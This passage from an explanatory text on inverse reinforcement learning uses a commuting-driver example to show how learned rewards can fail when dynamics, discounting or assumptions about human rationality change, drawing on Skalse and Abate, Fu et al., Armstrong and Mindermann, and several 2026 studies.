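On an ordinary evening, driving scores 0.48 higher than waiting under both rewards. Whichever reward is true, an optimal driver always drives, and a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 drives on 62% of these evenings. The two rewards differ only by next-state redistribution, so observing more ordinary evenings cannot show which one is true.

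On ice, a planner that uses A waits and a planner that uses B drives. If A is the driver's true reward, the planner with B earns 0 on average, when waiting would have earned 0.5. This loss grows as the road gets more dangerous. If the chance of a crash is q, driving is worth 1 − 2q under A, so waiting is better once q exceeds 25%. Under B, driving is worth 0.97 + q, which increases as a crash becomes more likely.

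The rewards for arriving home differ by only 0.03, while the rewards for crashing differ by 2.97. In general, if an outcome has probability p and its reward is wrong by Δ, a change to the common outcome of

−pΔ / (1 − p)

hides the error completely. With p = 0.01 and Δ = 2.97, that is −0.03. With a crash once in 10,000 trips, it would be −0.0003. The rarer the outcome, the smaller the adjustment that conceals a large mistake about it.

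The mistake shows up when the probability changes. If the chance of a crash goes from p to q, the two averages move apart by

Δ(q − p) / (1 − p)

which gives 2.97 × 0.49 / 0.99 = 1.47 for the icy road.

Storing only the average reward for each action doesn't avoid the problem. On an icy road, the planner would still use the average of 0.98 for driving, although the true average there is 0, so it would choose to drive.

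Such errors are easy to miss when they involve rare outcomes, but they can also involve common ones. Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of those three moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for trying to move right. If both also give the opposite values for the corresponding moves to the left, and zero for moves straight up or down, they predict the same behaviour everywhere on the slippery grid. If the floor dries and every move goes where the robot intends, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

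### A different discount factor

A planner may need to look further ahead than the driver did, or less far, but potential shaping cancels out along a route only if the planner discounts at the same rate as the driver. A mistake about the driver's own discounting is a separate problem, discussed later.

At the fork in the road, the driver's true reward was 1 for Go and 0 for Stay, and the shaped version was −4 for Go and −0.5 for Stay. With γ = 0.9 both send the driver home. For another discount factor, the shaped reward gives −4 for going at once and −0.5/(1 − γ) for staying forever. Staying is better when

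0.5/(1 − γ) < 4, that is, when γ < 0.875

At γ = 0.8, for example, the shaped reward gives a return of −2.5 for staying at the fork forever and −4 for going home, so a planner using it never leaves. Under the true reward, the driver still goes home, because going home returns 1 and staying returns 0 at any discount factor.

The drop in γ from 0.9 to 0.875 is already small, and with a larger potential, an even smaller drop changes the planner's choice. If the potential of the fork is 101 instead of 5, the rewards become −100 and −10.1, and the planner stays once γ falls below 0.899. If the potential is −100, the rewards are 101 and 10, and the planner stays once γ rises above 0.901. All of these reward functions fit the driver's behaviour at γ = 0.9 perfectly.

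### Shaping after the roads change

Two results on whether shaping does any harm when only the dynamics change seem to conflict because they are about different ways of writing the reward. Rawat and Rust write that shaped rewards predict different behaviour under new dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank every possible gamble over routes the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping and positive scaling, which implies that shaping is harmless under any dynamics.

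Suppose the road home now closes for the night soon after the driver reaches the fork. A driver who stays even once can't go home, and the trip ends with no further reward. Go still has the higher true reward, 1 compared with 0 for Stay. A planner that stored the shaped rewards by action has −4 for Go and −0.5 for Stay, so it chooses Stay and the driver is stranded. The −0.5 included a credit of 0.9 × 5 for being back at the fork with the road still open, and that credit no longer applies.

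If the reward also depends on the next state, the shaped value of staying and being stranded is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. Go is again better, at −4. But the driver was never stranded in the recorded trips, so a reward of −5 or +5 for that outcome would fit the behaviour equally well. Including the next state stops shaping from doing harm, but the observer still has the same difficulty as with the crash.

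### How far apart two rewards are

Skalse and Abate measure how serious such disagreements can be using their distance between standardised reward functions, which ignores differences in shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance belongs to a family called STARC ("standardised reward comparison"), and their main version runs from 0 to 1.

In the evening drive example, subtracting the mean of the two options on the ordinary road leaves 0.24 for driving and −0.24 for waiting under both A and B, so the distance between the two reward functions is 0. On ice, the same subtraction gives −0.25 for driving and 0.25 for waiting under A, and 0.485 and −0.485 under B. Rescaled to length 1, these are (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Half the straight-line distance between them is 1, the maximum, so the two reward functions are completely opposed on ice.

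With more options, the distance can take values in between. Each policy has a list of how often it produces each transition, after discounting. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. A reward function therefore acts like a direction in the space of policies, pointing towards the better ones. If θ is the angle between two standardised reward functions, the main STARC distance between them is sin(θ/2). It is 0 when they point the same way, 0.71 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposite.

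This picture explains why the distance limits regret. Let J(π) be the true total reward of a policy and d the distance between the true and the learned reward. If a planner moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under the learned reward, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × d × (largest J − smallest J)

where U is a constant that depends on the environment. When the angle is small, a step that doesn't lower the learned reward can't lower the true reward by much.

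The true loss also has a lower bound. For some pair of policies that the learned reward ranks this way, the loss is at least L × d × (largest J − smallest J), where L is another positive constant. A large distance therefore means that some choice between policies would lose a comparable amount of true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. On the icy road, the true range under A runs from 0 for driving to 0.5 for waiting, and a planner using B loses the full 0.5.

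### Why no small change is safe in general

Skalse and Abate prove two results about using a learned reward in a different environment. Both apply to optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy drivers and assume that the observer knows the driver's policy perfectly.

If the dynamics change so that even one action in one state has different outcome probabilities, then whatever policy the driver followed, the reward functions that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds for a change in discount factor, provided that the driver's action affects what happens next in at least one state. Otherwise, no action has later consequences, so the discount factor cannot affect which policy is best.

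A learned reward can be badly wrong in a new environment that is nearly the same as the original. In the crash example, the error is Δ(q − p)/(1 − p), and the data don't limit Δ, so the error can be large even when q − p is tiny. Suppose the chance of a crash rises from 1% to 1.1%. A reward of −1,001 for crashing and 11.1 for arriving home also averages 0.98 on the original road. On the more dangerous road its average falls to −0.03, so a planner using it waits at the office. The true average under A is still 0.978, well above the 0.5 for waiting, so this time the planner is too cautious.

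### Are these only worst cases?

Ordinary knowledge about people rules out reward B, which makes a crash better than getting home, and many of the rewards the theorems rely on. But that knowledge doesn't come from the driver's choices, and it doesn't determine how bad a crash is. A reward of −10 for crashing and 1.09 for arriving home also fits the behaviour and is just as reasonable as A. A planner with that reward stops driving once the chance of a crash passes about 5%, while a planner with A keeps driving until the chance passes 25%.

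Limiting the size of rewards helps more with small changes in the environment than with large ones. If every outcome's reward lies between −1 and 1, Δ is at most 2. A rise in the chance of a crash from 1% to 2% can then shift the average reward for driving by at most 0.02, but a rise from 1% to 50% can shift it by as much as 0.98.

Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions can make some of their negative results no longer apply. For example, if a reward function must be zero on all but one transition, no two candidates differ by shaping, and the theorem about discount factors no longer applies. They also sketch a probabilistic version, in which the true reward is likely to be simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards. The learned reward may then be close to the true one with high probability. In both cases, the restricted set must contain the true reward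 and exclude the harmful alternatives. But A, B and the version with −10 are equally simple, so looking for simple rewards would not separate them.

Economists have asked which predictions about a changed environment are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and Lars van der Laan and colleagues (2026) show that some predictions are identifiable even when the reward is not. Rawat and Rust quote the conclusion as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism".

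A learned reward can still give the right prediction after the environment changes. In the fork example, suppose somebody pays the driver a bonus worth 2 for each step spent waiting. Under the true reward, staying forever is now worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, compared with 1 for going home. Under the shaped reward, staying is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15, compared with −4. Both rewards predict that the driver will stay. The driver's gain from the bonus is also the same under both, since 20 − 1 and 15 − (−4) are both 19. A bonus of known size is added to the shaping terms without changing them, so they still cancel. They also cancel if an option disappears and the others keep their old consequences, as when the highway closes at a junction and the side streets are unaffected.

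These predictions require a noisy driver with a known β, because such a driver's choices reveal how much better one action is than another. An optimal driver's choices would fit a reward for Stay of either 0 or −1,000,000. A bonus of 2 would keep the driver at the fork in the first case and make no difference in the second. The observer also has to know the size of the change in units of reward, which is easier for a toll than for a more scenic road.

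A change in what actions lead to, such as the icy road, usually falls outside this protected group, because shaping terms calculated from the old probabilities no longer cancel. We can still calculate a definite answer. For example, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) estimates the value of a policy under replaced dynamics. But when such a quantity depends on the true reward, the method first needs a normalisation to fix that reward, and no amount of data can test whether the normalisation is correct.

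### Separating the reward from its shaping

Adversarial IRL is the best-known attempt to learn a reward that still works after the dynamics change. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the problem that the score inside the classifier ends up as log π(a|s), a mere copy of the policy. They therefore forced the score into the form

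f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where two neural networks learn g and h. The terms with h have exactly the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb it and leave the reward in g. After training, the researchers discard h and give g to a planner in the new environment.

They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the driver's value function plus a constant, under these conditions:

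- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- Each action has one certain outcome.
- Every state is connected to every other through a chain of links, where two states have a link if some state can lead to either of them in one step.
- Training reaches its optimum on behaviour that fits the maximum-causal-entropy model.

The restriction to states is hard to avoid, because Fu and colleagues also prove that a learned reward must depend on the state alone to give the right policy under all possible dynamics. If the driver cares about the turns themselves, no reward the method can learn will be correct.

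The condition that each action has only one possible outcome matters most for rare events. A more general theorem in the same paper omits this condition, but its proof relies on it. One step in the proof is that if two actions lead to the same average potential, every state they can lead to has the same potential. This holds when each action has one outcome, but with several, the averages can match even if the individual potentials differ. In the crash example, rewards A and B both depend only on where the driver ends up, yet they predict the same choices, so restricting the reward to states does not separate them.

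The method can still work when outcomes are random. Fu and colleagues tested it on small random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, where the agent earned a reward only for acting in one particular state. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant and gave an optimal policy after the researchers replaced the dynamics. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did little better than choosing actions at random. When four actions have different random outcomes in each of 16 states, the 16 potentials must satisfy 48 conditions, and normally only constant potentials do. The evening drive offers only one choice, so it imposes just one condition.

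### A maze with a moved wall and an ant with disabled legs

Fu and colleagues then tried larger simulations. In a maze, the demonstrator reached a goal by going round the left side of a wall. They then moved the wall so that only the right side was open. Only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward consistently led to the goal. The rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old path.

In the other test, the demonstrator was a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that ran forwards. The researchers learned a reward from its movements, then disabled and shrank its two front legs and trained a new policy with the learned reward. This ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a gait that appeared nowhere in the demonstrations. These are the average scores over five runs:

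| Method | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Copying the original policy | −58.8 |

The learned reward was clearly better than copying, but it achieved only about 41% of the score possible with the true reward. The earlier method scored about the same with and without the restriction to states, so the restriction alone doesn't explain the improvement.

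Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment has not changed. On Half-Cheetah, another simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892 in the original environment, compared with 1,840 for the version that could reward actions. The tests also favoured the method because the demonstrators were programs that the researchers had trained on a known reward, so there were no human habits or mistakes for the behavioural model to miss. Disabling the ant's legs changed how it could move, but did not change the probability of a disaster whose reward the data had left undetermined.

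Rawat and Rust describe how Lee and colleagues kept rewards for actions in their study of serialised fiction. Lee and colleagues used the option to stop reading as an anchor, with a reward of zero. Stopping leads to a state whose potential is also zero, which fixes the shaping term. They then simulated prices the platform had not tried, and predicted higher revenue from charging for the most engaging episodes and giving away the weaker ones.

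### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

After an assumption has fixed the reward, transferring it to a new environment with limited data is still a statistical problem. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a planner for city streets that must use the preferences of drivers on a closed test track. They allow the dynamics, the discount factor and the policy's degree of randomness to differ between the two environments.

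The obvious method is to estimate the reward on the track, then treat it as known and solve for the best policy in the city. Any error in solving the track's value equations then carries over directly into the city's rewards. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both places as one system, so that the estimate for the track takes account of how it will be used in the city. They prove that this cancels the leading effect of that error, the part proportional to the error. Both methods still have errors from limited observations of the track's or the city's dynamics. A test in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

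The guarantee for the joint method requires the track data to cover the situations that the best city policy will meet. The error bound depends on the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a state-action pair, after discounting, and how often the pair appears in the track data. If icy junctions make up 1% of the recorded decisions but half of those in the city, the ratio is at least 50 and the bound is correspondingly weaker. There is no guarantee if the recordings contain no ice.

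Both methods aim at the reward that the normalisation selects, and both assume that each action in each state has the same reward in both environments. That assumption fails for the evening drive if "driving" is a single action with an average reward, because the true average falls from 0.98 to 0 on ice. The analyst therefore has to model the crash as a separate state. But a normalisation fixes the average reward in every state under some chosen policy, and the driver has no choices left after the crash, so the normalisation in that state is simply the reward for crashing, which the analyst has to supply. If the analyst sets the rewards for arriving home and for crashing to zero and keeps waiting at 0.5, the model attributes the driver's whole preference to the act of driving, with a reward of 0.98. This model fits every ordinary evening perfectly, but the planner that uses it also chooses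 to drive on ice.

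## Separating what people want from how badly they plan

Suppose the driver takes the side streets every morning, although they take 14 minutes and the highway takes 12 on average. At least three explanations fit:

- The driver plans well and enjoys the view along the side streets. If the view makes up for 3 minutes of driving, the side streets are worth −11 and the highway −12.
- The driver only wants to arrive sooner but misjudges the traffic. A driver who believes that the highway jams more than one morning in five, twice the true rate, will expect the side streets to be faster.
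- The driver only wants to arrive sooner, judges the traffic correctly, and picks the worse road every time.

A navigation app should suggest the side streets in the first case and the highway in the other two. Ambiguities such as potential shaping remain even when the observer knows how the driver chooses actions based on what they want, but they do little harm while the environment stays the same. When the observer doesn't know how well the driver plans, the competing explanations lead to different route recommendations even for the trip the observer has been watching.

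### Behaviour as the output of a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is the planner, the process, rational or not, that turns R into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skills, false beliefs and biases. It is a process in the driver's head, not the navigation app that later uses the learned reward. A pair fits the observed policy π when

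p(R) = π

The observer in their argument already knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, so it could learn nothing more from watching.

Their first theorem is that for any reward function and any policy π, some planner maps that reward function to π. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever the reward is. If π is to take the side streets every morning, a driver with that planner takes them whether they love or hate motorways. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

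A Bayesian observer has the same difficulty. The probability of the behaviour under a given reward is

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p), where the sum runs over all planners p

This cannot be calculated until the observer supplies P(p), a prior belief about how people plan. Standard IRL assigns all the probability to a single planner, such as the Boltzmann-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann see the need for P(p) as an instance of David Hume's principle that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without some further assumption.

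To measure what a wrong guess could cost, they apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Let Reg(π,R) be the regret of policy π when R is the true reward, with all rewards between −1 and 1. For every policy π that the app might follow,

max Reg(π,R) over all R ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′,R) over all R and all policies π′

Whatever the app does, some reward function that fits the driver's behaviour makes the loss at least half as bad as the worst loss possible, because −R fits whenever R does. Suppose the best and worst policies under R differ in value by G. If the app's policy falls short of the best by x under R, it falls short by G − x under −R. The two losses add up to G, so at least one of them must be G/2 or more.

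If one road is worth 1 and the other −1, choosing the worse one loses 2 compared with choosing the better one. An app that always suggests the same road could lose the full 2. An app that tosses a coin loses 1 on average whichever road is better, and no other policy guarantees a smaller average loss. This bound applies to the worst case and doesn't show that this case is likely.

Watching the driver in other cities doesn't help if the observer can't rule out any planner. The same proof applies, because the observer can treat all the cities as one large environment in which the city is part of the state. A perverse driver, who wants the opposite of what an optimal driver wants and always picks the worst route by their own preferences, makes the same turns as the optimal driver in every city. More environments can reduce the ambiguity about what an optimal driver wants, but only because the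 observer already knows that the driver is optimal.

### Three explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs of a planner p and a reward R that fit any policy π. They call these pairs degenerate because they satisfy p(R) = π trivially.

| Planner | Reward function | What an app that maximises this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since all routes are equally good |
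| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Copies the driver |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Avoids whatever the driver does |

The second reward is closely related to the logarithm of the policy, and both only reproduce the driver's behaviour, including the mistakes. The third is worse because it penalises stopping, and the driver also stops at red lights.

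None of these is a plausible account of a real driver, but the observer needs a reason other than poor fit to reject them.

### Why simplicity does not exclude them

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. To make the rule exact, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They then argue in three steps:

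1. A program that outputs a fitting pair can easily be extended to output the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair has a much shorter description than the policy itself.
2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a few more symbols to output any of the degenerate pairs, such as "ignore the reward and do this".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant c of the shortest description that any fitting pair can have.

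A similar argument covers the perverse driver. If a planner and reward together fit the behaviour, negating both gives another pair that fits it with the opposite reward. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the description.

These results are proved only for programming languages that can express the basic operations briefly. In a specially designed language, the single character "0" could stand for the correct planner and reward, while every other pair took millions of characters to describe. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the correct one, but the language's designer would have had to know it beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the operations add at most c to the length of a description, and they leave the choice of how small c should be to intuition. How to define a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

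The last part of the argument is a conjecture. It holds that any reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, has a clearly longer description than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove this, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would already solve most of the problem. They give three reasons to believe it:

- Human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and how strong for wine.
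- A reasonable pair contains information that the policy lacks, namely how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In the degenerate pairs this shortfall is the same everywhere.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to wants for a very long time without finding one.

None of these reasons is conclusive. A reasonable pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, if people's choices come from something like wants combined with biases. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because their description of the policy would contain the reasonable pair. The second reason doesn't rule this out, since a short program can have many consequences that nobody has written into it. That reason would only help if calculating the shortfalls took substantial extra information.

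Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity may not help much. The proved part still implies that the reasonable pair and its negative differ in length by at most c. A small difference can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each additional bit, so 20 bits mean odds of about a million to one. But the proof doesn't determine which of the two is shorter, and the answer may change with the programming language, so an observer would be relying on the choice of language to decide whether the driver wants to arrive or wants not to.

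Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising long running times doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner takes no longer to run than the policy. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the reward of zero, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer could still use the first degenerate pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

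### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without the formal argument. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and using them to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers this problem wide open, even for a person who makes simple decisions in a toy world.

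His reason is that better prediction leads only to better imitation. To do better than the driver, the app has to identify which of the driver's choices are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair". The usual training method rewards accurate predictions. It can't teach a system to separate the good part of a decision from the bad, because both contribute to the prediction.

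Christiano also doubts that the question always has an answer. Human decisions come from many interacting processes, and if the brain optimises anything, it is most likely reproductive success, which is not what we mean by what a person wants. Progress in cognitive science might only show that the question was badly defined.

He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people behave almost rationally and a simple model of errors is roughly correct. The results with taxi drivers and Google Maps fit this view, at least for predicting routes. He expects the approach to fail for tasks such as designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences.

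### Assumptions supplied from outside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions to infer preferences. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and no amount of observation can supply them. One such assumption is that people are usually trying to get where they are going, and another is that being influenced by the digits of your social security number is a mistake.

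People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. If the driver arrives late every day and complains about it, most colleagues will conclude that the driver misjudges the traffic. The theorem applies to those colleagues too, so they must share assumptions that go beyond observation and simplicity.

Their agreement is good evidence that workable assumptions exist. It is weaker evidence that the assumptions are correct, and it doesn't show a programmer how to write them down. The agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

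Asking the driver doesn't avoid the need for assumptions. Saying "I only want to get to work quickly" is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that such statements usually report what people want. That assumption is reasonable, but the observer can't deduce it from the statements themselves.

It is an open question how much information an algorithm needs beyond observed behaviour. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases are enough for an algorithm to form the right categories. It can then read psychology papers and fiction as information about people, instead of as more behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close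 to a matter of taste, while hindsight bias and racial bias resemble neither anchoring nor each other. An algorithm that had learned from one kind of bias might misclassify the next. He offers no experiment to decide between the two possibilities.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The driver might take the side streets every morning but approve of the highway when comparing both routes in the evening. If the driver wants the same thing both times, the difference must come from a bias. The observer still has to decide whether the morning or the evening judgement is the better guide, so the comparison reduces the number of assumptions but doesn't eliminate them.

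Another source of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is even stronger. She calls either way, but an observer who could see her calculation could tell which she wanted. The observer would have to know what the parts of the calculation mean, which is hard to work out for a computer program with clearly named variables and much harder for a brain.

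### Learning biases where the reward is known

An observer might learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two ways of doing this. Both assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. The first also requires the observer to know what the person wants in some tasks, and the second also requires the person to plan nearly optimally.

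A morning when the commuter has a plane to catch could be a task with a known reward. If the commuter still takes the side streets, the view is probably not the reason, and misjudged traffic becomes the better explanation for ordinary mornings too.

The experiments used simulated people moving around small grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. There were six types of demonstrator:

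- an optimal one
- a short-sighted one that saw only nearby rewards
- one that gave in to temptations it had not foreseen
- one that foresaw temptations and took a detour around them
- one that was overconfident about where its moves would lead
- one that was underconfident about this

Each type also had a noisy version, for 12 demonstrators in all. A neural network built to imitate repeated use of Bellman's equations served as the planner.

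In the first method, the network learned to plan like the demonstrator from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, the network first learned to imitate an optimal agent, and then adjusted its planning and its estimates of the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour. The score was the true reward that an optimal agent would collect by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. These are the averages over all 12 demonstrators:

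| Method, using the same kind of network | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem experimentally. Without the optimal starting point, the network found a planner and a reward that together predicted behaviour better than any other method. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Yet the reward it inferred was almost worthless, and an observer who chose between the methods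 by testing their predictions, even on new maps, would have chosen this one.

Learning the planner introduced errors, because the network could only plan approximately. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, while the learned planners reached between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their results support that conclusion for the six demonstrators without noise. Over all 12, however, the exact algorithm averaged only 72%, because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones.

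The experiments included no real people, and every simulated demonstrator was reasonably good at the task, so it was fair to start from an optimal planner. Shah and colleagues also call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks. A driver who is late for a plane may check the traffic report for once, and that morning would then reveal little about how the driver plans on other mornings. Skalse and Abate expect every behavioural model to be misspecified to some degree, whether researchers write it by hand or learn it from data.

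### Short lists of plausible planners

In practice, nobody runs IRL over every possible program. Researchers choose a few psychologically plausible planners, and these don't include the planner that ignores rewards or the anti-greedy one. On this view, the theorem is correct but has little practical importance.

The reply is correct about the degenerate pairs. Limiting the planners to a short list is itself a normative assumption, but a fairly safe one, and it makes further observation useful again. For example, if the driver chooses a slow scenic road over a fast plain one when neither ever jams, misjudged traffic can't explain the choice.

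But the list doesn't settle the case of the commuter. "Likes the view" and "overestimates jams" are both ordinary explanations, and each needs only one number, the value of the view or the believed chance of a jam. Both predict that the commuter will take the side streets every morning, so even a thousand mornings don't help the observer choose between them or decide which road the app should suggest. In practice, these sensible alternatives matter more than the absurd ones, and the observer can't choose between them by favouring plausible planners.

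*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes more progress by adding an assumption about attention. Its robot learns from two sets of demonstrations. People give the first without guidance, and before the second, the robot directs their attention to features that the first left unclear. The method assumes one reward function throughout but a separate rationality parameter for each feature in each set, with high values for features the robot has just pointed out. If the commuter switched to the highway after a reminder to think about travel time, the method would attribute the earlier choices to inattention. That is plausible, but a driver might also take the reminder as an instruction and follow it.

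### People who learn from experience

Two studies from 2026 replace the assumption that people plan well with assumptions about how they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the person improves. Its main model is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step relative to the best policy shrinks towards zero over time. The observer sees the person's actions but not the rewards.

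An observer can then learn which action is best by assuming that whatever the person did last is what they want. When the person faces a single repeated choice, the total loss from following this rule is at most 1 more than the bound on the person's own total regret. But the observer can't learn how much better the best action is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating the full reward function, there is some no-regret learner for whom the error never shrinks. Recovering the full reward requires the stronger assumption that the person chooses Boltzmann-rationally and that their estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. The observer can then work out the differences in reward from how often the person takes each action.

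If the commuter is a no-regret learner and still takes the side streets after several years, the side streets must be the better route for that driver, probably because of the view. But a driver has to use the highway to learn about it. Someone who wrongly believes it is usually jammed may never try it and so never find out. The no-regret assumption therefore fails for drivers who make the mistake the observer wants to detect.

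Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who do get feedback but misread it. In their model, a person chooses repeatedly between options with good or bad outcomes, and the observer sees only the choices. Some people have a fixed bias in how they perceive outcomes. Suppose trips go well 90% of the time on the highway and 60% on the side streets, but a biased driver perceives good trips as good 50% of the time and bad trips as good 10% of the time. To this driver, the roads seem to go well 46% and 34% of the time. An unbiased driver with the same initial beliefs, in a town where the roads actually go well 46% and 34% of the time, makes every choice with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method using the choices alone can tell the two drivers apart better than chance. In their simulations, trained classifiers were right 50%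 of the time even after 800 choices, while an observer who also saw the outcomes could tell the two apart.

Unlike a fixed bias, confirmation bias depends on what the person already believes. The more confident the driver is that the side streets are good, the more likely the driver is to mistake a bad trip for a good one, and so may stay with the worse road forever. An observer can detect this bias by making every trip on the preferred road go badly, because an unbiased driver soon gives up on the road and a biased one does not. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types fairly reliably. The same test can fail for a fixed bias. Whether an observer can detect confirmation bias without intervening is still unknown.

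Biechy and colleagues did not test people, and they consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use. The test also relies on the normative assumption that everyone in the model wants the same good outcomes and differs only in how they perceive them, so a driver who keeps to the side streets through 16 traffic jams because they like the view would count as biased.

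## What happens when the model of human choice is wrong

Behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how they choose, so most IRL methods fix a model of how people choose in advance. No simple model describes people exactly. When the assumed model differs from how people really choose, which is called misspecification, the inferred preference can be reversed, even if only one number in the model is wrong.

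Suppose the commuter cares only about time, at −1 per minute, and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The highway takes 12 minutes on average and the side streets take 14, but the driver believes that the highway jams on 31% of mornings instead of 10%. The highway then seems to take 10 + 0.31 × 20 = 16.2 minutes, and the driver takes the side streets on nine mornings out of ten. An observer who assumes that the driver knows the true jam rate works backwards from those odds:

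Q(side streets) − Q(highway) = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The true difference is −2. If minutes are the only feature in the reward, the observer has to conclude that the driver enjoys extra time in the car, with a reward of +1.1 per minute. If the reward also has a term for side streets, the observer concludes that the driver likes them enough to make up for 4.2 extra minutes of driving.

More data only make the observer more certain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 2.9 after 100 mornings and from 2.13 to 2.26 after 10,000.

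The error of 4.2 is the error in the driver's belief, 21 percentage points, multiplied by the 20 minutes that a jam adds. If the driver had believed in a jam rate of 12%, the error would be only 0.4. But when more than 20 minutes is at stake, a slightly wrong belief can cause an error as large as 4.2.

### Beliefs, delay, risk and unknown options

People often overestimate their control over chance events. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) represent this by raising each outcome's probability to a power n and rescaling so that the total is 1. With n = 2, a driver treats a 1% chance of a crash as about 0.01%. If the driver's reward for a crash is −1,000, the risk lowers the apparent value of a trip by only about 0.1. An observer who knows the driver's other rewards but assumes the driver believes the true 1% would infer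 a reward of about −10 for a crash.

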